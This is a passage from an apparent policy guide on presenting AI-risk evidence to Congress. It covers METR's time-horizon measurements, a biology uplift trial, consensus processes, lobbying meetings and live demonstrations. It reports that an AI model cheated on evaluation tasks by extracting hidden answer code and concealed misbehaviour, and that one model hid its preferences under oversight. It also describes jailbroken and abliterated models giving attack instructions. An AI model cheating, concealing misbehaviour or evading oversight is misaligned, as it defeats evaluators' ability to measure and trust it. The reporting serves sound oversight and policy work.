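Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is one half. The curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If β is 1, it is a quarter as long.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Even among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon, an agent may always complete some and always fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

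In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

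| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because METR has few very long tasks. The Decoder counts five, out of 228, that take a person 16 hours or more, so the results on a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

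A careless brief might read, "Independent testers found that OpenAI's new model can work alone for 11 hours, and possibly for 270." This wrongly presents the hours as the model's running time, and it omits the 50% success rate and the fact that METR tested only technical tasks with clear answers. It also presents 11 and 270 as one range of uncertainty, when they come from different scoring rules. A campaigner who wanted to alarm the office could quote only the 270 hours, which is nearly seven working weeks, while a company lobbyist could quote only the 11.3. METR doesn't trust either figure, although the 11.3 comes from its usual method.

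An accurate version fits in three sentences:

In June 2026, the outside evaluator METR could not reliably measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, because it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model has about even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person 11 hours. That figure rises to 71 hours if METR ignores cheating and to more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of its best rivals and could not fully automate AI research. However, OpenAI supplied some of that evidence and had to approve METR's report before publication.

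Short news reports can convey the main point. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the score depends on the scoring rules and that a horizon is not continuous running time. Comparisons between models are riskier. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

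The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

One of METR's conclusions is particularly easy to misrepresent. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents where the model concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because that suggested the company would also detect something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Saying that a cheating model reassured METR would mislead readers, but omitting the reassurance would make METR sound more alarmed than it was.

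#### What an office could do with it

The June result is more useful for writing a testing law than for deciding whether the government should restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, on which it is weak evidence. If Congress set a legal threshold in hours, a company and a regulator could take the same test runs, score the cheating differently and disagree about whether the model had crossed it. A drafter could avoid this by requiring evaluators to report the result under each scoring rule.

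A bill could also guarantee evaluators the right to publish safety conclusions after they remove trade secrets. METR's account of its own independence supports this option. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

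Both options assume that time horizons measure something relevant to policy, which critics dispute. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its sample of people is small and biased. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance.

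METR (2026), a January note by one of the original study's main authors, concedes much of this. It acknowledges that some work needs a success rate above 98% before it is worth automating, and that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It argues that the measurements span such a large range that they can show the rate of improvement even when each one is imprecise. That is a good reason to use the long-run trend as evidence about well-defined software work, but it does not help predict what will happen to office jobs.

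In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times longer than those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. He derived the METR-style figures from a broader capability index, so they are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements. Even so, the gap is large enough that no one should equate a 16-hour horizon with two days of an employee's work.

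Anyone briefing an office now should also check METR's newer results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents evidence on how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

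### A null result from a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments treat help with biological weapons as one of the most serious risks from AI, but much of the evidence comes from written tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

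Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI, so neither the researchers nor the judges could easily favour one result.

The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

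Other measures looked better for AI. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have had no effect or made success less likely.

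The randomised trial does not prove that AI gives amateurs no help in making bioweapons, though someone who opposes regulation could present it that way. The researchers left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the process from start to finish. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also covered only novices, and a trained scientist may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions.

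Someone who supports regulation could instead report that "AI made novices 40% more successful" and leave out the main result and the width of the interval. They could also report only the participants who attended nearly every session, among whom the cell-growing result was statistically significant. A third tactic is to dismiss the trial because the models are old. The newest model available to participants did come out in August 2025, six months before the paper. But recruiting and training people takes longer than releasing a model, so disqualifying trials for age alone would rule out every laboratory study.

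Participants used models without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so they may have received more help than a member of the public would. That makes the null result somewhat more reassuring about the models of the time, but it does not make the result reassuring about later models or models whose safeguards users can remove.

A fair brief might read:

> In a mid-2025 trial, AI access did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the core laboratory steps for making a virus: 4 of 77 people with AI succeeded, against 5 of 76 with only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. It tested simplified tasks with models from 2025, and does not show how much newer models could help novices or how much any model could help trained scientists.

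A policy office could pay for another trial with current models. By a standard approximation, that trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from such a low starting point. Because that would be a much larger study, the office might prefer easier tasks or a longer trial, either of which could produce more successes. It might also ask for step-by-step progress to be a main measure from the start, so that nobody has to rely on an analysis chosen afterwards.

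An aide is also likely to ask who funded the research. Two of the funders each had a representative on the advisory board: Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity philanthropy, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. The researchers say they consulted funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. It is better to volunteer this than to have a lobbyist bring it up later.

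### Joint statements of the evidence

A single study is easy to dismiss by citing another. Staff also complained to Kirshenbaum that groups of scientists arrive separately with different messages. A consensus report, in which many researchers jointly state what the evidence shows and where they disagree, could help with both problems. Bommasani thinks AI policy has several ways to produce evidence, a few ways to summarise it and no proper process for forming a consensus about it.

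The best-known summary is the International AI Safety Report, which came out of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, led the 96 experts who wrote the 2025 edition. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. Bommasani considers it the best summary. The report records agreement that people should judge the risks of open AI models by how much they add to existing dangers, though experts disagree about how much they add.

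The United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition, which Bengio's team released in February. A researcher therefore can't present it in Washington as something the US government has accepted, and an aide in a Republican office may see the refusal as a reason to ignore the report, even though the refusal has no bearing on whether the science is right. The report is most useful for finding the relevant studies, which a brief can then cite directly.

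The 2026 Singapore Consensus is narrower, recording agreement on priorities for technical safety research but not on laws. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took part following a meeting in May. The main change from 2025 was an emphasis on societal resilience, meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop.

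A note in the document sorts the research priorities by policy area, so roughly the first step of translation is already done. Under biological and chemical security, for example, it calls for studies of how much AI improves an attacker's abilities and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. An office could use that to justify funding a successor to the novice trial, but not to claim that experts agree on how high the risk is.

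The Singapore group's breadth may both help and hurt it in Congress. It shows that American and Chinese researchers can agree on what needs study, but the contributors include employees of Alibaba and Huawei, which could put off offices that are wary of China. They also include staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean government AI institutes, but nobody from CAISI.

#### A consensus process at NeurIPS

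Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest annual machine-learning conference, to run a process for forming consensus. Over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers across the field respect it. He argues that this process would include more scientists than an appointed panel and be less political than a summit of governments. He suggests three inexpensive pilots: a year-round working group, a track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

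He would begin with questions that delay policy and depend heavily on technical expertise, such as which evaluations are good enough for a law to require and how to decide which models a law covers. President Biden's executive order on AI applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a useful stand-in for risk.

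Bommasani's model is the IPCC, whose authors discuss the evidence until they agree or record their disagreement, without voting. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. He acknowledges that IPCC reports can play down extreme possibilities, because scientists find it easier to agree on expected outcomes. That is a serious problem for AI safety, where experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

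Bommasani argues that policy belongs at NeurIPS because the conference already accepts work on it. Some researchers will object to a policy role, or say that the field is too divided to agree on anything, and he replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before years of joint work. People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. He is less convincing on the influence of AI companies over a conference that depends on them for funding. He suggests managing it much as NeurIPS handles conflicts of interest in paper reviews, but those rules cover individual reviewers, not the conference's own finances.

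Speed is the other difficulty. The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years, while the models in the biology trial were out of date within months. An annual survey at NeurIPS would be much faster than an IPCC assessment, and even a count of how many researchers trust a particular evaluation would give congressional staff information they currently lack. The survey would be less useful during a fast-moving crisis.

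### How much evidence should Congress require?

Better summaries will not settle how much evidence Congress should wait for. Bommasani thinks policymakers should give great weight to rigorous evidence and scientific consensus. Without them, Congress could set a threshold that burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones, and it rarely finds laws easy to correct. Any well-connected group can also present its preferred rule as a safety measure when the evidence is weak.

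Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani cites. They worry that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that industries can use calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for years. They do not object to evidence itself; Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

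With AI, companies also decide which outsiders can test a model before release and what internal information they see, so a company can ask for better evidence while controlling the access needed to produce it. METR's agreement with OpenAI is an example of this control, even though both sides cooperated. Some harms may also leave little time to learn from experience. For example, conclusive proof that AI helps people make a dangerous virus might not come until someone has made one.

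The best reply to the tobacco comparison is that it assumes, without showing, that the evidence for AI risks is already strong. Tobacco companies cast doubt on strong evidence, but the evidence for some AI risks is mixed, as the biology trial shows, and a person who points this out may be right. Treating every request for evidence as a delaying tactic would also make it impossible to discover that a feared risk is small. Bommasani accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but he prefers to pursue them aggressively so that governments do not have to act without them.

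The two positions are closer on what to do next. Casper and his co-authors want early regulation to concentrate on finding and studying risks. A law that required companies to report serious incidents or give independent evaluators access would produce evidence without assuming that the worst predictions are correct. It would still impose costs on companies, which might also object to disclosing sensitive information, but justifying it would take much less proof than justifying a ban on a model.

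An office considering stronger measures can set its standard of evidence before the results arrive. It might decide, for instance, to support mandatory safeguards if a sufficiently large trial finds that current models at least double novices' success in the laboratory. The threshold is a political judgement as well as a scientific one. Setting it in advance also helps to distinguish caution from stalling, because someone who needs more evidence should be able to say what result would change their mind, and should support the study that could produce it.

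## Meetings and live demonstrations on Capitol Hill

A brief is more effective when someone is there to answer questions about it, and in Congress that usually means a half-hour meeting with an aide. Most of what outsiders know about such meetings on AI safety comes from the people who asked for them. The most detailed account is by Orpheus, who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. His evidence is early, from about six months after ChatGPT came out, when few offices had settled views on AI, and he is assessing his own work. Orpheus and hath note that staff are polite to visitors and will not say that a meeting wasted their time.

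Two campaign groups have described longer efforts. The Center for AI Policy pressed Congress for mandatory safety audits from 2023 to 2025. ControlAI, a non-profit whose campaign began with the British Parliament, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A technical researcher would bring a different message but get and use a meeting in much the same way.

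### From the first email to the follow-up

Orpheus had little policy experience, so he first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional aide. Several encouraged him, but one fairly prominent person told him not to go. Orpheus rehearsed with policymakers he already knew, asked them for blunt feedback, and used lower-stakes meetings to learn what worked.

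He emailed a long list of aides who handled technology policy and met those who answered. In about 10% of the offices, the member was thinking of introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. That is only five to seven offices, assuming each meeting was with a different one. Most of the others lacked the time or interest to lead. The 10% figure is too old to use for today's offices, and the aides who replied were probably keener than average. Still, a visitor with time for ten meetings should start with members who have sponsored AI bills or who sit on the committee responsible for the subject.

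A visitor can also write to many offices, since this takes little effort. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) says she began ControlAI's British campaign by looking for politicians interested in AI. That was slow, and more politicians than she expected answered emails from a stranger. She also kept writing to people who had not replied, and none of them got angry and some thanked her.

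In a short email, Orpheus named his employer, made one or two points about what the Center for AI Safety did, and mentioned that he was preparing a response to a Commerce Department consultation on AI accountability. He doubts he would have got nearly as many meetings on another subject. Offices now hear from many more people about AI, so a researcher probably needs to put the finding and the decision it affects in the first two sentences of an email.

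The Center for AI Policy also met staff through expert panels and happy hours. Green-Lowe says the panels, on AI and music, education or national security, drew aides who already cared about those subjects but had never heard of his organisation. The happy hours were also meant to reach new staff.

#### The conversation

Orpheus opened by asking whether the aide had questions about AI or would rather hear about his work. Most wanted him to start. He introduced himself, said that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined a few ideas from his consultation response, and then stopped to let the aide speak. The questions were usually of four kinds:

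- basic facts, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones
- why anyone thinks AI could cause human extinction
- other problems with AI, such as deepfakes
- how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China

In some of his best meetings, he heard what the office was working on. A visitor who talks for most of the half hour will not learn that. Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for US activists, allots 22 minutes to the visitor's introduction, evidence and solutions, which leaves eight for questions and the ask.

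Aides often asked the Center for AI Policy, "What does group X think about your policy?" Green-Lowe explains that most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, which depends on who supports and opposes them. Researchers seldom prepare for this question. Before proposing that CAISI run a new test, for instance, a researcher should find out whether the affected companies would object and whether another safety group is asking for something different.

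García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises visitors to say when a question falls outside their field rather than guess, and to say how certain they are of each claim. She thinks politicians distrust confidence because everyone who lobbies them is confident.

Scripted answers are risky for the same reason. If an aide says that experts disagree, Torres suggests replying that even the lowest estimates put the danger from AI at 10%. That is wrong, as people discussing *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay that urges advocates to be blunter, showed by pointing to informed sceptics who put the risk at around 1% or less. An aide who has met one of those sceptics will wonder what else in the script is wrong.

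#### The handout and the ask

Orpheus's consultation response was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished he had written something much shorter. Halfway through his visits, he began carrying a printed page that explained the Center for AI Safety and summarised his proposals. He also wished he had brought business cards, which people seemed to love.

Staff most often wanted draft legislation, which he did not have. He was proposing that companies obtain a licence for advanced AI systems, and many aides asked for a short version written like a bill. He came to think that people take visitors more seriously when they bring one. The Center for AI Policy published a full model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors, which it hoped would appeal to Republicans. Few technical groups need to write a full bill. A paragraph setting out what an evaluator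 must report would give an aide something to edit, although a charity should check the lobbying rules before handing it over.

The ask has to be something the person in the meeting can do. One British politician interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises possible next steps earlier. Torres's sheet proposes that the office request a classified briefing on AI risks from the intelligence agencies, which a member can do with a letter. It also proposes an international treaty, which no single office can deliver.

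García Martínez recommends deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are essential. For a researcher who wants independent testing before release, it may not matter much whether CAISI or an accredited company does the testing, but it would matter if a redraft let the developer choose which results to publish.

Congressional offices also ask organisations to endorse their bills, and three offices put the Center for AI Policy's endorsement in their press releases. Green-Lowe says that his was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. He worries that Congress took the other groups' silence to mean that experts did not consider the risk important. Some groups may not have known about the bill, or may have had no staff free to read it.

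#### Afterwards

When Orpheus finished his consultation response, he sent it to everyone he had met and wrote a personal note to the aides who had shown strong interest. He judged success by whether people then sent him further questions, introduced him to colleagues, or asked him to work on proposals with them. Only a minority did, but he thinks most of the benefit came from them.

About four aides, or roughly one for every 12 to 18 meetings, became what he considered strong allies, people who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along. He found nothing that predicted which aides would become allies, though he acknowledges that four is a small sample. Many other aides told him they were worried about AI and glad someone was working on it, but had no plans to do anything themselves.

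A single meeting probably changes few priorities. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argues this in *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), citing research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on doorstep conversations with voters. A ten-minute conversation moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 53rd. The comparison is loose, because those voters already had opinions on the subject. An aide can learn in one meeting that whistleblower law leaves out AI developers, but making that gap one of the office's priorities is likely to take several meetings, with more than one visitor.

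### Three efforts compared

| | Orpheus | Center for AI Policy | ControlAI in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June 2023 | June 2023 to 2025 | Since mid-2025 |
| Reported contact | 50–70 staff meetings | 406 congressional meetings | Over 100 members of Congress and staff |
| Main request | Feedback on ideas for overseeing advanced AI | Mandatory audits of the most advanced AI | A global ban on superintelligence |
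| Reported response | About four strong allies, introductions to two members | Three offices accepted edits to draft bills | Mainly counts of briefings |

The Center for AI Policy came closest to the steady contact that company lobbyists maintain. Green-Lowe says it held 30-minute meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Its 406 meetings average just over 50 a quarter, so "most" must mean a fairly small group in key offices and committees.

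The three accepted edits are better evidence of influence than the number of meetings, because an office had to change its draft. Green-Lowe says the edits strengthened the powers or independence of proposed safety officials. He does not name the offices because he says doing so would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts. None of the three bills passed. He made these claims in a failed appeal for money. Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the organisation was winding down. A later postmortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blames both hiring mistakes and funders who set too high a bar for advocacy. Green-Lowe had warned that closing would damage the group's relationships in Congress. A new organisation would have to build its own relationships with aides, even if it copied a model bill.

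ControlAI's American figures are harder to interpret. ControlAI says that it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff, without saying how many were members, but elsewhere on the same page it says that it has given over 100 briefings. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. Ninety offices would be about a sixth of Congress, which is wide reach for a year's work, but the count does not show how senior the people ControlAI spoke to were.

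### British lessons in American meetings

ControlAI's published advice on briefing politicians comes from Britain, where García Martínez briefed members of the House of Commons (42%), the House of Lords (35%) and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures (22%). Some Americans present it as experience of Congress. Torres's sheet and its download page, which was last updated in April 2026, both describe it as lessons from "140+ congressional briefings", but none of the 140 was with a member of Congress. Torres made the sheet and the page with material from ControlAI and the campaign group PauseAI.

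She met politicians in 126 of the 140 briefings and only staff in the other 14. In Washington, outsiders mostly meet staff, who cannot make a public commitment on the spot and have to explain the visit to a boss who was not there.

| Lesson from Britain | Does it transfer to Congress? |
|---|---|
| Keep writing after silence | Probably. Offices in both countries get more mail than they can answer. |
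| Offer a concrete next step | Yes. Congressional aides asked Orpheus for the same thing. |
| Tell every party the same thing | Yes. Aides move between offices and talk to each other. |
| Admit what you do not know | Yes. Kirshenbaum's interviewees expected visitors to exaggerate. |
| Rehearse new arguments on staff | Only in part. Aides are the main audience, so a poor rehearsal costs more. |
| Ask politicians to sign a public statement about extinction | Unclear. The political cost of signing is different. |

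ControlAI's British statement cites warnings about extinction and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Staff and members of Parliament told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about one in three of the politicians she had briefed had signed, and Andrea later put the share at about one in two. ControlAI reported 125 supporters by May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

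A member of Congress would take a bigger risk by signing a similar statement. Members of the House of Lords do not face election, and the British signatories could appeal to a promise their government had already made. García Martínez herself mentions that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections against politicians who seemed insufficiently supportive of AI development. The British campaign shows that early advice about what politicians will tolerate can be wrong, particularly when it comes from a handful of people, but its results can't be used to predict how many American politicians would sign.

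### Whether to lead with extinction

Advocates with the same concerns about AI disagree about how to open a meeting. Some think a visitor who fears human extinction should say so at once. Others would begin with a risk that lawmakers and staff already worry about, such as fraud or cyberattacks, before raising more severe ones.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that advocates should raise the risk of extinction at once. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Soares argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so advocates who treat extinction as a shameful subject teach them to dismiss it. He describes a dinner where he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The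 official replied that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years.

Soares also argues that a modest request can make a grave warning look insincere. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares thinks politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a young industry, because people who expected everyone to die would have asked for more than annual reports. Someone who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concedes that the veto fits both views.

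Most of his evidence comes from responses to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it in private would endorse it in public. This suggests that politicians can hear a blunt message without taking offence, but that hearing it does not make them act. The official at the dinner needed no persuading, so the story is weak evidence of how a sceptical aide would respond.

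The evidence for starting elsewhere is also thin. In Seismic's 2025 report *On the Razor's Edge*, people came to worry about AI's larger risks through things they already cared about, such as jobs and mental health. CeSIA's head calls the report nearly the only systematic work on the question, and its subjects were not congressional aides. One person who replied to Soares's essay objects more narrowly that a visitor should not treat a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener then feels unable to ask why. Soares mostly agrees. By courage he means naming the main problem plainly, which he considers compatible with telling a senator politely that the two of them need not agree.

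Some people who have tried the gentler approach have reservations about it. Orpheus included the possibility of people losing control of AI in a longer list of dangers but seldom dwelt on it. He would stress it more if he did the meetings again. CeSIA took the page on risks off its website to look more institutional. Its head now regards that as a mistake, but still thinks a first meeting sometimes goes better without the full argument. The Center for AI Policy used both approaches. At its launch, it promised to be explicit with policymakers about extinction risk, but it also used panels on music and education to meet them.

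Congressional offices have both kinds of concern. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable that April. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about military AI refusing lethal orders on moral grounds. Then Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, but urged serious federal funding for safety research. People who disagreed about whether AI could cause extinction could therefore have supported the same funding request.

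Some offices may not be ready for Crane's question. CeSIA's head counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed loss of control or AGI (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). That is less than 8% of Congress, though up from a handful of members in early 2023.

A technical researcher should usually start with the risk that their finding concerns. Someone who has measured how often a model helps with cyberattacks can open with cyberattacks, while someone who has caught a model deceiving its testers has a direct reason to bring up loss of control. If the aide asks whether AI could kill everyone, the researcher should give a plain answer, even if the truth is "I think it's unlikely" or "I don't know." A researcher who considers the danger substantial should also avoid saying that even a tiny chance deserves attention, because this misstates their view and many people have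 heard the argument so often that they ignore it.

### What lawmakers have seen

A demonstration can show in seconds what takes several minutes to explain, and it gives people something to talk about afterwards. On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy brought groups from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building. Green-Lowe says in the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) that congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments. Representative Bill Foster, who supported the event, toured the exhibits for half an hour.

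The student group MIT AI Alignment ran two of the stands. Its *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI* describes one that used an artificial voice to hold automated phone conversations and included recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered. The other was about AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them. Both stands offered policy recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic voices and outside safety audits.

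Some of the claims went beyond what the exhibits showed. The students based their deception stand on an experiment in which one model hid its preferences when it detected human oversight, and concluded that AI systems in general have the ability and tendency to deceive. One experiment with one model cannot establish how common the behaviour is. A virus design on a screen may not work, and the Center's statement mentions no laboratory test.

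#### Models without safeguards

The House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door session, open to all House members, on 22 April 2026. Researchers and students from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works with the Department of Homeland Security, brought American and foreign AI models that would answer almost anything. Battafarano reports in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* that members of Congress typed requests alongside the students.

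The researchers also showed the effect of safeguards by presenting two models' responses to a request to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, while the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, told Nickel (2026) that he asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds (*House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*). Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado said that models without safeguards also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

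Members left the demonstration alarmed, and in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, Representative August Pfluger of Texas calls the experience "very scary" and says that AI needs guardrails. The models had no guardrails because someone had removed them. "Jailbreaking" usually means tricking a model with a cleverly worded request, which the company that runs it can try to block. NCITE's researchers also used "abliterated" models, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that makes the model refuse. Abliteration requires access to the model's inner workings, so it is mainly a problem with models that people can download and alter. A law that required ChatGPT to have better safeguards would not change a file already on someone's computer. Lawmakers who want to address what they saw would have to consider what developers release, or how to stop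 attackers at a later step.

#### The companies' own briefings

In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the committee's staff a classified briefing on new models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told Axios it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week and one with the White House. The talks covered the danger to critical infrastructure, such as water systems, and the White House's accusation that China was copying American models.

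Anthropic returned in May to demonstrate its Mythos model live for committee members. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from full public release because the model could find and exploit security flaws. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that members watched the model identify software vulnerabilities and reason through them. They also asked about safeguards, advanced chips for China, and whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department was affecting other agencies' use of its models.

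A committee aide told GovExec that the May demonstration reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Members had also seen dangerous abilities in April, but had responded by asking for guardrails. Both responses are reasonable, but a company with models to sell has an obvious interest in expanding agencies' access. Independent evaluators could usefully attend, or brief the same staff a week later, to explain what the demonstration left out.

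Even a striking demonstration may persuade people only of the danger it shows. CeSIA's head found that Mythos helped in European government meetings about cyberattacks, but that officials' concern did not extend beyond them. Some officials still asked whether it was just hype.

### From "it can happen" to "how often does it happen?"

A successful demonstration proves that something is possible, at least for the people who built it, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely the same thing is outside the demonstration. If an audience sees one attempt and it works, the standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 100%. If the presenter made 50 attempts beforehand and showed the only one that worked, the observed success rate was 2%.

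Even a model that complies with every harmful request may add little to the danger. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some crime and, without AI, 1% of them, or ten, succeed. If a model raises each person's chance to 3%, 30 will succeed. If its answers are no better than a web search, there will still be ten. An audience watching the model answer would see the same thing in both cases. A model's answers may not turn into results. In the 2025 biology trial, for example, AI access did not significantly improve novices' success.

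Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity panel, said after the April session that easy access to the tools makes it more likely that the wrong person gets one. He is right, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether the model's answers are correct, and whether those people can follow them. The published accounts of the session mention a comparison with a safeguarded model but not with an ordinary search, and they do not say whether a specialist checked the answers. A closed session protects dangerous details, but it also prevents outside experts from pointing out such gaps. NCITE also concealed the names of the models, so nobody else can repeat the test.

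A presenter can correct for most of this without making the demonstration dull:

- Say how many times the team tried and how many attempts worked. Letting the audience choose the requests, as NCITE did, also makes it harder to show only the best results.
- Put the same request to a search engine and an older model, so that people can see what the new one adds.
- Ask a specialist to check the answers beforehand, and tell the audience whether they were right without displaying the details.
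- List what a person would still have to obtain, learn or do before causing harm.
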